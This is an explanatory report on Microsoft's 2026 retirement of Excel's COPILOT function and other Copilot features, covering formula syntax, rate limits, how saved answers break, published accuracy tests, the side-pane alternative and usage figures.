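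MAI Playground is free to anyone with a Microsoft account. It is a website for trying AI models that Microsoft has built itself, and Office Watch's *Microsoft’s MAI Playground* found three on offer:

- MAI-Voice-2 reads text aloud in 15 languages and can change its tone, for example to sound sad or whisper.
- MAI-Image-2.5 makes pictures from written descriptions and edits them.
- MAI-Transcribe-1.5 turns recorded speech into text in 43 languages.

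When Office Watch tried the image tool, only a faster version called Flash was available, and it returned an error unless the description was very short. A fourth tool, meant to combine the models in spoken dialogue, was marked "Temporarily Unavailable".

The voice model may be a reasonable substitute for people who made audio clips in Labs. Office Watch found no tool for making 3D models, so Copilot 3D users would have to look outside MAI Playground.

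## How Excel's COPILOT function worked and how its removal was announced

Excel's COPILOT function put AI answers in a worksheet and updated them when the underlying cells changed, as SUM does with its result. Microsoft opened a preview in August 2025, postponed the general release several times and removed the function on 14 September 2026, after 32 days' notice. Answers already in workbooks remained, but each one turns into an error the next time Excel recalculates it.

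### What went into a formula

Microsoft gave the function's general form as `=COPILOT(prompt_part1, [context1], [prompt_part2], [context2], ...)`. Each prompt part was an instruction in quotation marks, and each context was a cell or range containing the material to work on. Users could leave out the parts in square brackets, so `=COPILOT("Five ice cream flavors")` was a complete formula.

Excel joined the function's arguments, in order, into a single prompt. One of Microsoft's examples was `=COPILOT("Classify", B1:B10, "into one of the following categories ", A1:A4)`. The model received the word "Classify", the ten values in column B, the rest of the instruction and the four category names in column A. Because the categories were in cells, a user could rename one without editing the formula.

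People could also put the function inside other Excel functions or feed it the result of another formula, as Pidgeon, a director on the Excel team, explained in the launch announcement, *You can now bring AI to your formulas with COPILOT function in Excel*. For example, an IF formula could skip the request for rows with no text. Microsoft had already tried an AI function, LABS.GENERATIVEAI, in an experimental add-in called Excel Labs.

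### A worked example

Pidgeon's example was a set of comments about a new coffee machine, in cells D4 to D18. The formula was `=COPILOT("Classify this feedback", D4:D18)`. Suppose someone typed it into cell E4:

1. Excel read the fifteen comments and added them to the instruction.
2. It sent the combined prompt over the internet to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model running on Azure.
3. E4 showed #BUSY! while Excel waited. A similar formula covering 40 comments took about 30 seconds in Chris Menard Training's *Excel COPILOT Function Is Going Away*.
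4. The model returned a list of labels. Excel put the first in E4 and the others in the cells below, down to E18.

Excel users call the last step spilling. Only E4 contained a formula, and the fourteen cells under it displayed the rest of its result.

The instruction didn't name any categories, so the model had to choose them. It might have sorted the comments into positive and negative, or by subject, such as taste and noise. To get particular labels, users had to list them in the prompt or refer to cells that contained them.

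If the user corrected a comment in D9, Excel reran the formula because one of its inputs had changed, just as it would rerun a SUM. Chris Menard Training pointed out that editing one cell made the function process every row again. The model could give different answers to the same prompt, so correcting D9 might also have changed the label next to D12.

Microsoft warned that results could change even if the inputs stayed the same, partly because it might replace the model. This made the function better suited to a running summary of incoming comments than to figures already in a report. Users who wanted to keep an answer had to turn it into a fixed value.

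### What the function could not see or produce

The model received only the instruction and the cells named in the formula. In *Introducing Excel's New COPILOT Function*, an article for the accountancy body ICAEW, Bastick (2025) asked for a quarterly summary of sales figures but left the column headings out of the range. The result had a column called "Sum of Values", although the heading "Sales" was in the source table. When Bastick included the headings, the column names in the result made sense.

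The function also could not access other files or an organisation's internal data. It did not run in workbooks labelled Confidential or Highly Confidential. In April 2026 it was still unavailable in the European Economic Area.

The function's output also had limits. When Bastick asked for a PivotTable, Excel's interactive summary table, it returned an ordinary block of values. At launch, it returned dates as text, so users had to convert them before Excel could treat them as dates. Pidgeon also warned that it could omit rows from large results. If it was classifying comments, one missing row could put every later label beside the wrong comment.

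Bastick found it hard to check the function's work because the cell contained only the request. Someone auditing an ordinary formula can follow the calculation from one cell to the next, but COPILOT didn't show how the model got from the request to the answer.

### Why 1,000 formulas took at least 90 minutes

Microsoft allowed 100 calls to the model every ten minutes. Excel made a call each time a COPILOT function calculated, regardless of how much data the formula covered. A formula containing two COPILOT functions used two calls, according to Bastick.

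This made a great difference to anyone with a long list. Suppose a user had 1,000 comments and put a separate formula beside each one:

- 1,000 formulas at 100 per batch made 10 batches.
- The first batch could run immediately, and each of the other nine had to wait another 10 minutes.
- 9 × 10 = 90, so the last batch could not start until 90 minutes after the first.

The actual time would have been a little longer, because the last batch also had to run. Microsoft advised anyone who hit the limit to wait ten minutes and try again, which suggests that users had to restart the formulas themselves.

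At launch, the 1,000 formulas would have taken twice as long. Pidgeon also gave a limit of 300 calls an hour, so the last 100 formulas could not have started until three hours after the first. Microsoft's support page from April 2026 lists only the ten-minute limit, so the company may have dropped the hourly one by then.

The formula `=COPILOT("Classify this feedback", A1:A1000)` counted as one call. Pidgeon recommended this approach to people who needed more capacity, but a range that long could make the prompt too large or cause the missing rows that Pidgeon had warned about. Ten formulas covering 100 comments each would probably have been safer, and they would have used only ten calls.

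One advantage of separate formulas was that editing a comment reran only the formula beside it, leaving the other 999 labels unchanged. But if all the formulas referred to the same list of categories, changing one category repeated all 1,000 calls.

When a call failed, Excel showed one of three codes with a short message. Each code covered two problems, so users had to read the message to know what to do.

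| Code | Message | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| #CONNECT | Short-Term Limit Exceeded | The user had made more than 100 calls in ten minutes |
| #CONNECT | Server Timeout | The server had not replied; a simpler prompt might help |
| #VALUE | Prompt Error | Excel could not evaluate the prompt |
| #VALUE | Prompt Too Large | The instruction and the cell data were too long together |
| #BLOCKED | License Not Found | Excel could not find a Copilot licence; signing in again might help |
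| #BLOCKED | Confidential Workbook | The workbook had a Confidential or Highly Confidential label |

### The tasks Microsoft warned against

Microsoft recommended the function for work "where deterministic accuracy is not required" and suggested using it to summarise text, classify comments, make up sample data and draft short text such as product descriptions.

It told users not to use COPILOT for arithmetic, and to use ordinary functions such as SUM and AVERAGE for anything that had to be accurate or repeatable. It recommended XLOOKUP for finding data in a workbook, and advised against using COPILOT's output in financial reports, legal documents and other high-stakes work.

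These warnings ruled out much of what people do in Excel. Bastick joked that accuracy matters in almost any Excel calculation, and Windows Central's *Microsoft is ditching the COPILOT function in Excel before it even launches* (2026) called the limits "quite restrictive". Microsoft seems to have expected people to ignore the warnings. At launch, Pidgeon said the company was looking into guidance for users who entered unsuitable requests, such as "Sum these values".

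COPILOT was still useful within those limits. Excel has plenty of functions for adding up numbers but, as Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) observed, no ordinary function can sort messy customer feedback into categories. People who followed Microsoft's advice and kept COPILOT out of their accounts could still easily have come to depend on it for a regular customer survey.

### What changed during the preview

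The main improvement was web access. Until at least April 2026, the function could not search the internet, and its model had no information from after May 2024. Microsoft therefore warned people not to ask it for recent information.

By June, the function could search the web for things such as upcoming holidays in a city named in a cell, according to Microsoft's *COPILOT Function*. Microsoft had removed the warning about recent information and promised that references to the sources were "coming soon". Without them, a user could not tell from the worksheet where a fact came from. About two months later, Microsoft announced the end of the function.

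At launch, Pidgeon wrote that the model would "evolve and get more capable over time", but in June 2026 Microsoft still listed the same version of gpt-4.1-mini, dated April 2025. The limit of 100 calls every ten minutes also remained.

More people could use the function by then, although it remained a preview. Microsoft first released it on Windows and Mac to testers with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, according to its *What's New in Excel (August 2025)* (2025). Microsoft later added Excel on the web, and by April 2026 its support page also covered iPhones. The page described the requirement more broadly, as a licence for "premium Copilot features". Penta took this to mean a Microsoft 365 Premium subscription, but that can't have been the only licence that qualified, since the first users had a business licence.

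### The release date that kept moving

Microsoft's public roadmap originally scheduled the function to leave preview in November 2025 on the web and December 2025 in the desktop app. A moderator on Microsoft's forum found these dates after Keown (2025) asked in October 2025, in *When is =COPILOT( available for use?*, when people with company Copilot licences would get the function.

Microsoft postponed both releases, according to a log of roadmap changes kept by cloudscout.one (2025). On 17 November, it moved the web version to February 2026. On 24 January, it moved both the web and Windows versions from February to March. According to the same log, Microsoft also added a Mac version in December, listed for February.

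The longest delay came at the end of February 2026, when Microsoft moved the desktop release to December in *Excel* (2025), its roadmap entry for that version. Microsoft also set the web and Mac releases for that month.

| Date of the roadmap information | Web | Windows | Mac |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | November 2025 | December 2025 | Not yet listed |
| 18 December 2025 | February 2026 | February 2026 | February 2026 |
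| 24 January 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 | Not known |
| 27 February 2026 | December 2026 | December 2026 | December 2026 |

TechRadar reported that Microsoft had "originally" planned to launch the function in January 2027, but the roadmap had once listed November 2025. The latest planned date supported by direct evidence is December 2026. Microsoft could have postponed the release by another month between February and August 2026, but no known copy of the roadmap lists January 2027.

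A nine-month delay could be an early sign that Microsoft had doubts about the function, although Microsoft was still working on it and added web search after the delay. In August, according to Penta, Microsoft updated the roadmap to say it would not go ahead with the feature. The function had been in preview for almost 13 months when Microsoft removed it.

### What Microsoft told administrators

Microsoft announced the removal of Excel's COPILOT function on 13 August 2026 in notice MC1454373, *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available*. The function's users had about as much warning as Podcasts users and much more than Group Chat users.

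Individual subscribers in the preview programs don't get Message Center notices, so they had to learn about the removal from Microsoft's support page or the press.

Microsoft told administrators that "no admin action is required", and they had no setting to change. But it also recommended that they update training material, inform the people affected and move any work that depended on the function to other Copilot tools, which was a fair amount of work for administrators whose colleagues used COPILOT every week.

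The notice gave no instructions for finding the formulas or saving their results, although Microsoft's support page already explained how to turn answers into fixed values to stop them from changing.

Penta thought few people were likely to have the function in a working file, because it required both a paid plan and membership of the Insider preview program. Office Watch objected that the Insider group was not small, since Microsoft works hard to persuade paying customers to join. Neither gave a figure. Penta's estimate seems more likely, because Insiders did not necessarily use this function, but Office Watch was right that these were paying customers whom Microsoft had encouraged to try it.

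### The confusion over existing formulas

In the notice, Microsoft did not say what would happen to existing COPILOT formulas. It wrote that users would "no longer be able to create new formulas" with the function after 14 September, so readers could reasonably have thought that their old formulas would continue to work.

Microsoft wrote on the support page that the function would "no longer be available", as quoted in GPT for Work's *COPILOT function retiring*. Office Watch compared the two statements on 17 August and called Microsoft's explanation "as clear as mud". It asked whether old formulas would still return results or show errors, and advised readers to assume the formulas would break.

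The two documents agreed more than Office Watch suggested. Microsoft had also written in the notice that it would remove the function from Excel, which is hard to reconcile with old formulas still working. The sentence about new formulas caused most of the doubt. But neither document made clear whether existing answers in a workbook would stay, disappear or turn into errors.

Microsoft had answered this by 24 October in a revised version of its support page, *COPILOT Function*. A cell containing the function keeps showing the last result Excel stored, called a cached value, until the cell recalculates. It then returns #NAME?, the error Excel gives when it doesn't recognise a name in a formula.

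Office Watch's advice was therefore sound, although the formulas don't all break at once. There are no known user reports from after 14 September, so Microsoft's description is the only evidence of how this works in practice.

### How an old workbook can fail months later

In the coffee machine example, the cached answers last only until Excel tries to run the formula again. Someone who opens the workbook in October still sees all fifteen labels in E4 to E18. In November, a colleague fixes a spelling mistake in D9, which makes Excel rerun the formula. E4 changes to #NAME?, and the fourteen cells below it go blank because they were only displaying the rest of its result.

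Other parts of the workbook may depend on those cells. A COUNTIF formula that counted the "Positive" labels would now return zero, because COUNTIF ignores errors and would find no matching text. Someone who looked only at that total could conclude that nobody liked the coffee machine.

A workbook with a separate formula in each row would fail more gradually. Correcting one comment would break only the label beside it, and the other labels would keep their stored answers until someone edited their rows.

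### How to turn the results into fixed values

People can still save answers that Excel has not tried to recalculate. Microsoft's method was to copy the cells and paste them back as values, which replaces the formula with its result. Office Watch added a way to find the formulas first. With a few precautions, the steps are:

1. Make a copy of the workbook and avoid editing any cells that the COPILOT formulas refer to.
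2. Press Ctrl+F and choose Options. Search for COPILOT, with "Look in" set to Formulas and "Within" set to Workbook.
3. Copy the text of each formula into a separate document, because it contains the prompt. Press Esc to leave the cell, since pressing Enter would make Excel recalculate it.
4. Select every cell that displays part of the result. Press Ctrl+C, then Ctrl+Shift+V.

Users need to select the whole block in the last step, because replacing only the formula in E4 with its value would keep the first label and lose the other fourteen.

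If #NAME? has already appeared, closing the workbook without saving should bring back the stored answers. If someone has saved the workbook since, an earlier version may still have them.

The saved prompts are useful for repeating the work in the Copilot side pane. Microsoft's revised support page pairs three old formulas with nearly identical requests to type there, but `=COPILOT("Classify sentiment", B2:B100)` becomes a request to classify the entries in B2:B100 "and add the result in a new column". The formula didn't need that instruction because its answer always started in the formula's own cell.

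People who want to keep using an AI formula in worksheet cells need another company's product. GPT for Work sells an Excel add-in with a =GPT() function that refers to cells much as COPILOT did, and says the function doesn't have COPILOT's limit of 100 calls every ten minutes. Office Watch considered it the most direct substitute but advised treating the maker's claims with caution. Switching would mean rewriting each formula, so it makes most sense for worksheets where the text changes often and the labels must be updated to match.

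## Tests of the COPILOT function and of the side pane that replaced it

The COPILOT function did badly in published tests that asked it for facts or sums, but well in one that asked it to sort and tidy text, which was closer to the work Microsoft recommended it for. Chris Menard, who ran that test, also tried the side pane and judged it a good replacement. The pane does replace the function well for jobs that an ordinary formula can do, such as extracting ZIP codes, but not for labels that have to change when the text changes.

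### Facts and arithmetic in the launch version

Bastick tested the function in August 2025, just after its launch and before it could search the web. The function correctly listed the 27 members of the European Union, but when Bastick asked for the states of Australia, it included the Australian Capital Territory and the Northern Territory, which are not states.

Bastick then gave it the names of five products, their first-year sales and their annual growth rates, and asked for sales over five years. The table looked convincing, but one figure was 22,517 instead of 22,497, an error of less than 0.1% that a reader would be unlikely to spot. Every figure for the final year was wrong, some more noticeably. An ordinary formula multiplying each year's sales by one plus the growth rate would have given the right figures.

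Microsoft had told people not to use the function for arithmetic, so this was a test of misuse. But Excel displayed the wrong numbers like any others, with no error code. Bastick suggested that Microsoft had to find a way to combine the language model with Excel's own calculation engine. The side pane later did roughly that in one of Menard's tests, by writing an ordinary formula.

Office Watch's *Excel’s Copilot() Function Can Be Dangerous in the Wrong Hands* tested even simpler sums. The formula `=COPILOT("sum the numbers above")` returned 15, and adding the word "all" produced a different wrong answer. Office Watch could not work out where the 15 came from.

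The model had probably never received the numbers, because the formula didn't refer to any cells. Office Watch also tried `=COPILOT("sum the numbers in cells C1:C3")`, but the cell range was inside the quotation marks, so Excel would have sent the characters "C1:C3" rather than the cells' contents. These tests are therefore weak evidence of how well the model could add, but it is worrying that it returned a number when it had nothing to add up.

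### Office Watch's lists of airports, presidents and countries

For Office Watch's *Excel’s COPILOT() Function Gets Facts Wrong*, the testers started with one of Microsoft's own examples, a list of airports, and made the requests more demanding:

- **Australian airports.** They asked for airports in cities of more than half a million people. The list omitted Gold Coast, Canberra and Newcastle. Gold Coast did appear in another result on the same worksheet, after small changes to the prompt that should have made no difference.
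- **British airports.** The same request for the UK left out Gatwick and London City. Gatwick appeared when the testers also asked for distances from a location, but London City was still missing.
- **US presidents.** The lists were fine until the testers asked for the presidents in order of age at inauguration, youngest first. George Washington and other early presidents then disappeared, and the rest were in order of inauguration date.
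- **Members of the United Nations.** The function listed 194 countries, although the UN has 193 members. Two of the 194, Vatican City and Palestine, are observers. That leaves 192 members at most, so at least one was missing.

Headings appeared or disappeared after unrelated changes to a prompt. The wording "show headers" sometimes produced headings with no data under them, and the testers got better results with "include headers".

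Office Watch was looking for mistakes and didn't report how many prompts it tried, so nobody can calculate an error rate from its examples. The examples do show that the function could drop items from a list without warning, and that rewording a request could change which items it dropped. A spreadsheet user may adjust a prompt to add a column and not notice that a row has gone.

The web search that Microsoft added later might have filled in some of the missing airports and countries, but it would not necessarily have helped with the sorting. No one is known to have repeated these tests on the later version.

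Office Watch's guide *Discover the COPILOT Function in Excel* called AI "great for analysis and interpretation" but not a dependable source of data. Menard tested analysis and interpretation, because the worksheet already contained everything the model needed.

### Menard's comparison with the side pane

Shortly before Microsoft removed the COPILOT function, Menard tested it and the side pane on real tasks and published the results on Chris Menard Training. Menard "loved" the function but had argued in an earlier post, *RIP =COPILOT()*, that the pane covered its main uses.

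| Task | COPILOT function | Side pane |
|---|---|---|
| Rate 40 survey comments as positive or negative | About 30 seconds; labels that updated; one comment rated "Mixed" | At least slightly faster, in Menard's judgement; 26 positive and 14 negative, as fixed text |
| Extract ZIP codes, the five-digit US postal codes, from 26 addresses | About 20 seconds; a code for every address | "Very fast"; a code for every address, from a REGEXEXTRACT formula |
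| Rewrite the 26 addresses in the usual order | Not tried | About 15 seconds |

The comments came from a cafeteria survey, and Menard used nearly the same prompt in both tools. The prompt asked for "a positive or negative rating", so "Mixed" was not an option. The pane's totals add up to 40, so it gave every comment one of the two requested labels, and the tools disagreed about at least one comment.

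It isn't obvious which was better. One survey respondent praised the salad bar and asked for more protein in the same sentence. A cafeteria manager might want that comment marked as mixed, but someone producing a simple count would not.

Menard checked a few of the function's ratings and agreed with them, but did not report rating all 40 comments by hand or comparing the two columns. The test is decent evidence that both tools could do the job, but it doesn't show which was more accurate. Menard liked that the pane also supplied totals without being asked. Getting the same totals with the function would have required two COUNTIF formulas.

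**The ZIP codes.** Some addresses had the code at the end and others had it at the front. The function's prompt described a ZIP code as five consecutive digits. In the pane, Menard added an instruction to ask which number to use if an address contained two five-digit numbers. The pane found no such address and filled the column with this formula, adjusted for each row:

`=REGEXEXTRACT(C2,"\d{5}",0,0)`

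REGEXEXTRACT is an ordinary Excel function that finds text matching a pattern, so the ZIP code updates when someone edits the address. The formula also kept the zero at the start of 07112, a Newark ZIP code. Excel normally drops a number's leading zero, but REGEXEXTRACT always returns text, according to Microsoft's *REGEXEXTRACT Function*.

Menard spot-checked the addresses rewritten in the third task and found that, for example, "38412 908 Pine Ridge Dr, Fairfax, VA" had correctly become "908 Pine Ridge Dr, Fairfax, VA 38412". Menard then asked the pane to check that all 26 new addresses ended in a ZIP code of at least five digits, and it reported no exceptions.

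Menard said this ability to check its own work was "worth the switch" by itself. But an address with a misspelt street or the wrong five digits would have passed the check. The formula `=D2=RIGHT(E2,5)` would have tested the digits better, because it compares each extracted code, already in column D, with the last five characters of the new address and doesn't depend on AI.

Menard concluded that the pane was as fast as the function or faster "on all three tasks". But Menard never ran the third task with the function, and for the first two gave times for the function but only impressions of the pane's speed. The pane was probably fast enough that speed is no reason to miss the function, but the evidence doesn't show much more about their relative speed.

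The samples were also small. A tool that got one address in ten wrong at random would still have about a 6% chance (0.9^26) of getting all 26 addresses on Menard's list right. A perfect score makes a very high error rate unlikely, but someone with 5,000 customers could still have hundreds of wrong codes. Menard recommended checking far more than a couple of rows in real work.

### Whether the side pane replaces the function

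Microsoft says the pane supports "many of the same AI-powered tasks" as the function, including summarising, classifying and generating text, and searching the web. Menard's first task is evidence for the claim about classification, and there is little reason to doubt the rest.

Office Watch objected that a chat in a side pane "is not a formula". A formula stays in the workbook, updates when its inputs change, fills a range of cells and is visible to anyone who opens the file. Office Watch argued that a person has to read a chat answer, judge it and paste it in by hand. Penta similarly said that a company that had built a monthly process on the function would have to rebuild that process rather than send the same request to the pane.

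Office Watch was wrong that people have to paste the pane's answers into the workbook. They have to do so only in the chat-only mode. Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel* describes an editing mode in which Copilot changes the workbook directly. Microsoft has also said that this mode, "Allow editing", is on by default for many users. In Menard's tests, the pane filled the columns itself.

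The objection about updating is harder to dismiss. Menard replied that the pane can write live formulas, as it did for the ZIP codes, and that these don't make Excel reprocess the whole column after one edit. For this kind of work, the pane's answer is better than the function's. A REGEXEXTRACT formula gives the same result every time, isn't subject to a limit on AI model calls, and keeps working if Microsoft withdraws the pane. Colleagues can also read the formula to see how it works.

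That reply depends on being able to describe the job as a rule. "Five digits in a row" is a rule, but there is no equivalent for a favourable comment. Someone could try a formula that looks for an approving word:

`=IF(ISNUMBER(SEARCH("fresh",A2)),"Positive","Negative")`

It would correctly label "The salad bar is always fresh" as positive, but it would also label "The fish is never fresh" as positive and "Lunch was delicious" as negative. Adding more words would fix some of these mistakes and introduce others. Judging a comment requires a language model, and when Menard tested the pane on that task, it responded with fixed text.

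Suppose the cafeteria repeats its survey every month, and an assistant pastes the new comments over the old ones in A2 to A41. The COPILOT function would have rated the new comments automatically. With the pane, the October ratings stay beside the November comments until someone asks for new ratings. Excel shows no error, and the totals still add up to 40. A user can put the prompt and the date it was last run in a cell above the ratings, but somebody still has to remember to run the prompt again.

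Fixed text has an advantage once the work is finished, because the ratings in last year's report won't change. For a one-off survey, the pane is an adequate replacement for the function and may be better. Office Watch and Penta are right about recurring work that requires judgement.

The COPILOT function was modestly more transparent than the side pane. A colleague could read the function's prompt in the cell but not the model's reasoning, and the cells that the pane fills with ratings contain neither.

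### When the ZIP code formula picks the house number

Live formulas can also be wrong. A person on the MrExcel forum, in *extract zip code numbers from the left of an address gsheets*, wanted to extract the ZIP code from this address:

13910 Poway Rd, Poway, CA 92064

The right answer is 92064. The formula from Menard's test would produce something else:

1. `\d` stands for any digit and `{5}` for five of them in a row, so the pattern is any run of five digits.
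2. Excel searches the address from left to right and finds 13910, the house number.
3. The first 0 after the pattern tells Excel to return only the first match. It returns 13910 and never gets to 92064.

The result looks like a ZIP code, so Excel has no reason to show an error.

Menard mentioned this problem as a weakness of the COPILOT function, which might confuse the two numbers. But the function's language model might have identified the number before "Poway Rd" as a house number, which the pane's formula can't do. Menard's instruction to ask about ambiguous addresses covered the 26 in the worksheet that day, but it isn't part of the formula. If someone adds the Poway address next month, the formula will return the house number without warning.

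The slightly stricter pattern `\b\d{5}\b` would still match 13910. Its two `\b` markers only require the five digits to stand alone, which prevents Excel from taking part of a longer number, such as an unbroken phone number. Excel suggested this pattern in an earlier test of a different feature, described in Chris Menard Training's *Excel Formula Completion*. When BennettM930 (2024) asked about ZIP codes on Microsoft's forum in *Excel Help*, one reply recommended the same pattern and another asked whether there would ever be a five-digit house number.

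If every address ends with its ZIP code, the pattern `\d{5}$` solves the problem, because the dollar sign requires the digits to be at the end. It would return 92064 for the Poway address. It would find nothing in Menard's Fairfax address, where the code came first. For a mixed list, it is safer to mark the doubtful rows:

`=COUNTA(REGEXEXTRACT(C2,"\b\d{5}\b",1))>1`

The 1 after the pattern makes Excel return every match, and the rest of the formula tests whether there is more than one. The formula returns TRUE for the Poway address, which flags it for a person to check. Unlike the pane's question, this check stays in the workbook and can cover addresses added later.

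### AI formulas that other companies still offer

Google has a close equivalent in Sheets, its spreadsheet program. Users type `=AI("prompt", range)` and Google's Gemini model puts text in the cell. Google began releasing the function to paying customers in June 2025 (Google, 2025), so Office Watch was out of date when it wrote in August 2026 that Google was still testing it through an experimental program. In July 2026 Google was extending it to another 11 languages (*Fill with Gemini in Sheets now available in 11 additional languages*, 2026). It was available on several business plans and, for individuals, with Google AI Pro or Ultra.

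When someone edits a comment, Google Sheets, unlike Microsoft's function, keeps the old rating and marks the cell as out of sync until the user refreshes it. In the monthly survey, the assistant would have to click a button to update the ratings, but would at least see that they were old. Google warns that Sheets won't prompt anyone to refresh the result if the user builds the comment into the prompt with the & sign instead of giving it as a separate range.

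Unlike COPILOT, the function also can't be used inside another formula, such as IF. According to a March 2026 copy of its help page, Google limited each batch to the first 350 selected cells, up from 200 at launch.

Google has continued to develop the related Fill with Gemini feature, which lets people use the AI function without writing a formula. Sood (2026), in *Gemini in Google Sheets is getting faster, smarter, and easier to trust*, reported in late October that the feature could process up to 3,000 cells in one request and show the web source for each answer in its cell. As Sood pointed out, a source doesn't guarantee that an answer is right, though it makes checking easier. A link beside each airport on Office Watch's list would have helped a user check the listed airports but not find the missing ones.

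People who want to stay in Excel can use the =GPT() add-in. According to its maker, it doesn't require a Copilot licence and lets users choose a different model for each formula. There is no known independent test of it on tasks like Menard's, so it makes sense for anyone considering it to try it first on a few dozen rows they have already labelled by hand.

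## Microsoft's stated reasons, an internal memo and the usage figures

Microsoft gave a public reason for four of the six cuts, but little of what it wrote explains why it chose those features. In a leaked staff memo, the head of Copilot wrote more directly that the company had removed what wasn't working. But reports of the memo name only Podcasts and Copilot Labs, and no known public figure shows how many people used any of the six features. Microsoft probably removed the Excel function as part of a separate clean-up of Copilot in Excel, which began before the two apps merged.

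### The reasons Microsoft published

Microsoft gave reasons for three of the cuts in its FAQ about retiring features, and for a fourth in its notice about Excel. Each reason explains the cut only if it shows why Microsoft dropped that feature and kept others.

| Feature | Microsoft's public reason | Does it explain the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Group Chat | A focus on "streamlined, high-quality interactions" | No, it could apply to any feature |
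| Mico in voice chat | Microsoft had learned from the character, which had more room to grow as a tutor | Partly |
| Copilot Labs | A more unified approach would make experiments easier to find and improve feedback | Yes, but the replacements don't fit it well |
| Excel's COPILOT function | Streamlining Copilot in Excel | Partly |
| Podcasts | None | No |
| Deep Research | None known | No |

Microsoft did not say what was cluttered or poor about group conversations. It said it was using lessons from Group Chat elsewhere in Copilot, but did not name them.

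Its answer about Mico is more specific. Tutoring sessions give the character more to react to, which is a sensible reason to put Mico in Learn Live but not to remove it from voice chat, where users who disliked the character could already turn it off.

Microsoft said it closed Labs to bring its experiments together, but it sent Labs users to two places, Frontier and MAI Playground. The change may have simplified things for Microsoft, which no longer had to run Labs alongside Frontier, but not for its users.

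On the Podcasts page, Microsoft answered the question of why the feature was no longer available by giving the retirement date and thanking customers for their feedback. In its notice about Deep Research, Microsoft described what would change and directed Premium subscribers to Researcher. Microsoft may have wanted to stop running two similar research tools, which would explain why it retired Deep Research but not why it limited Researcher to Premium.

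Microsoft wrote that removing the function from Excel would streamline Copilot while keeping AI help available "through a supported interface". The function was only a preview, but Microsoft could have released it as a finished product. Windows Central complained that the explanation "lacks details". Chris Menard Training took Microsoft's position to be that Copilot in Excel already did everything the function did, but Microsoft promised only "many of the same" capabilities.

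### What Andreou told staff

On Thursday 2 July 2026, Jacob Andreou sent Copilot staff a 1,200-word memo about the merger. The Information, a technology news site, saw a copy and published the first report that day. It reported that Microsoft was cutting unwanted features to "earn the right to exist" in customers' eyes.

Other outlets added details from The Information's reporting. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft follows Anthropic and OpenAI into the AI super app race*, Andreou wrote that the team had "stripped out what wasn't working", including Podcasts and Labs. Copilot was to focus on "real work". According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Merges Enterprise and Consumer Copilot Apps* (2026), Andreou's cuts included underused features built for Copilot tools in some of Microsoft's business products.

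The two examples are compatible, because Andreou could have listed several kinds of feature. But the PYMNTS account uses "underused" to describe business features and doesn't mention the consumer Podcasts feature. GeekWire came closer to a general statement about popularity, writing that Andreou cited the need to move on from features that "weren't gaining traction".

GeekWire also quoted a longer version of the memo's best-known phrase, "earn and respect the right to exist in our customers' lives". In The Decoder's account, Andreou was referring to the Copilot app as a whole. Office Watch treated the phrase as a test of individual features and wrote that Podcasts and Labs had failed it. That is a fair reading of the memo's tone, but there is no sign that Andreou scored features one by one.

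None of these accounts says that Andreou named Group Chat, Deep Research, Mico or the Excel function. Andreou may have given only examples, or Microsoft may have decided on the other cuts later. The memo is therefore good evidence about two of the six features. It also helps date the decision on those two, because Andreou wrote about them in the past tense more than six weeks before Podcasts closed.

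Andreou had described the same approach more politely in public. *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft’s AI strategy* (Herrera, 2026) quoted Andreou as saying the moment was "about focus and urgency" and reported that Andreou was eliminating surplus versions of Copilot.

### What later articles added to the memo

Office Watch wrote that Microsoft dropped Podcasts and Labs because "hardly anyone used them" and because neither gave businesses a reason to pay for Copilot. It credited The Decoder and The Information for its account of the memo but gave no usage figure for either feature. Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft will fold every Copilot product into one app this August* also said the two would close "because of low use".

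These articles describe the same memo, so they don't independently confirm each other. "What wasn't working" may well mean that few people used the features. It could also mean that they cost too much to run, worked badly or brought in no money.

Some writers also credited the memo with figures that were already public. IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption* said Andreou disclosed for the first time that customers had paid for Copilot on fewer than 4.5% of Microsoft 365's 450 million commercial seats, and that only 20% to 30% of paying users used it in a given week. Collab365 Spaces attributed the same numbers to the memo.

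The first number was already public, because Herrera had published it on 27 June, five days before the memo. Anyone could also work it out from Microsoft's own announcements, which gave 20 million paid seats out of 450 million, or 4.4%. Windows Latest's *Copilot is everywhere in Windows 11, but almost nobody is paying* (2026) attributed the figures to an industry report and mentioned the memo separately. Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* traced the weekly usage figure to surveys of businesses.

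Andreou could have repeated both numbers to staff. But if the 20% to 30% figure came from outside surveys, it is a rougher estimate than an internal Microsoft count would be, and IDM's readers would have mistaken it for an internal count.

### How many people use and pay for Copilot

The best-documented figures are for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid version for workplaces. A paid seat is a licence for one person, whether or not that person uses it.

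| Date Microsoft gave the figure | Paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats | Share of 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 seats |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 3.3% |
| April 2026 | 20 million | 4.4% |
| July 2026 | Over 30 million | About 7% |

The number of paid seats had therefore doubled in six months, and the 4.5% figure was out of date within weeks of the memo. IDM cited the new total of 30 million but still put weekly paid use at close to 1% of all commercial seats, an estimate based on the old total. If 20% to 30% of 30 million people used Copilot each week, that would be 6 million to 9 million people, or up to 2% of the 450 million commercial seats.

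Microsoft has given a more favourable account of how often people use Copilot, which UC Today reported in *Copilot’s Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams*. The comparison in that title is hard to reconcile with the surveys if "engagement" means the share of licence holders who open Copilot, but Microsoft may have been measuring how much active users do with it instead.

Foley (2026), of the research firm Directions on Microsoft, noted that the seat count also excludes consumer subscriptions and people who use Copilot Chat at work without the extra licence. Microsoft said there were "multiples more" of those chat users than paid seats.

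Microsoft doesn't publish a user count for the consumer Copilot app. The app analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that it had 38.5 million monthly users in July 2026, compared with 1 billion for ChatGPT, according to GeekWire. UC Today cited Sensor Tower's February estimates of about 6 million daily users for Copilot, 82 million for Google's Gemini and 440 million for ChatGPT. Because the February figures count daily users and the July figures count monthly users, they don't show whether Copilot grew.

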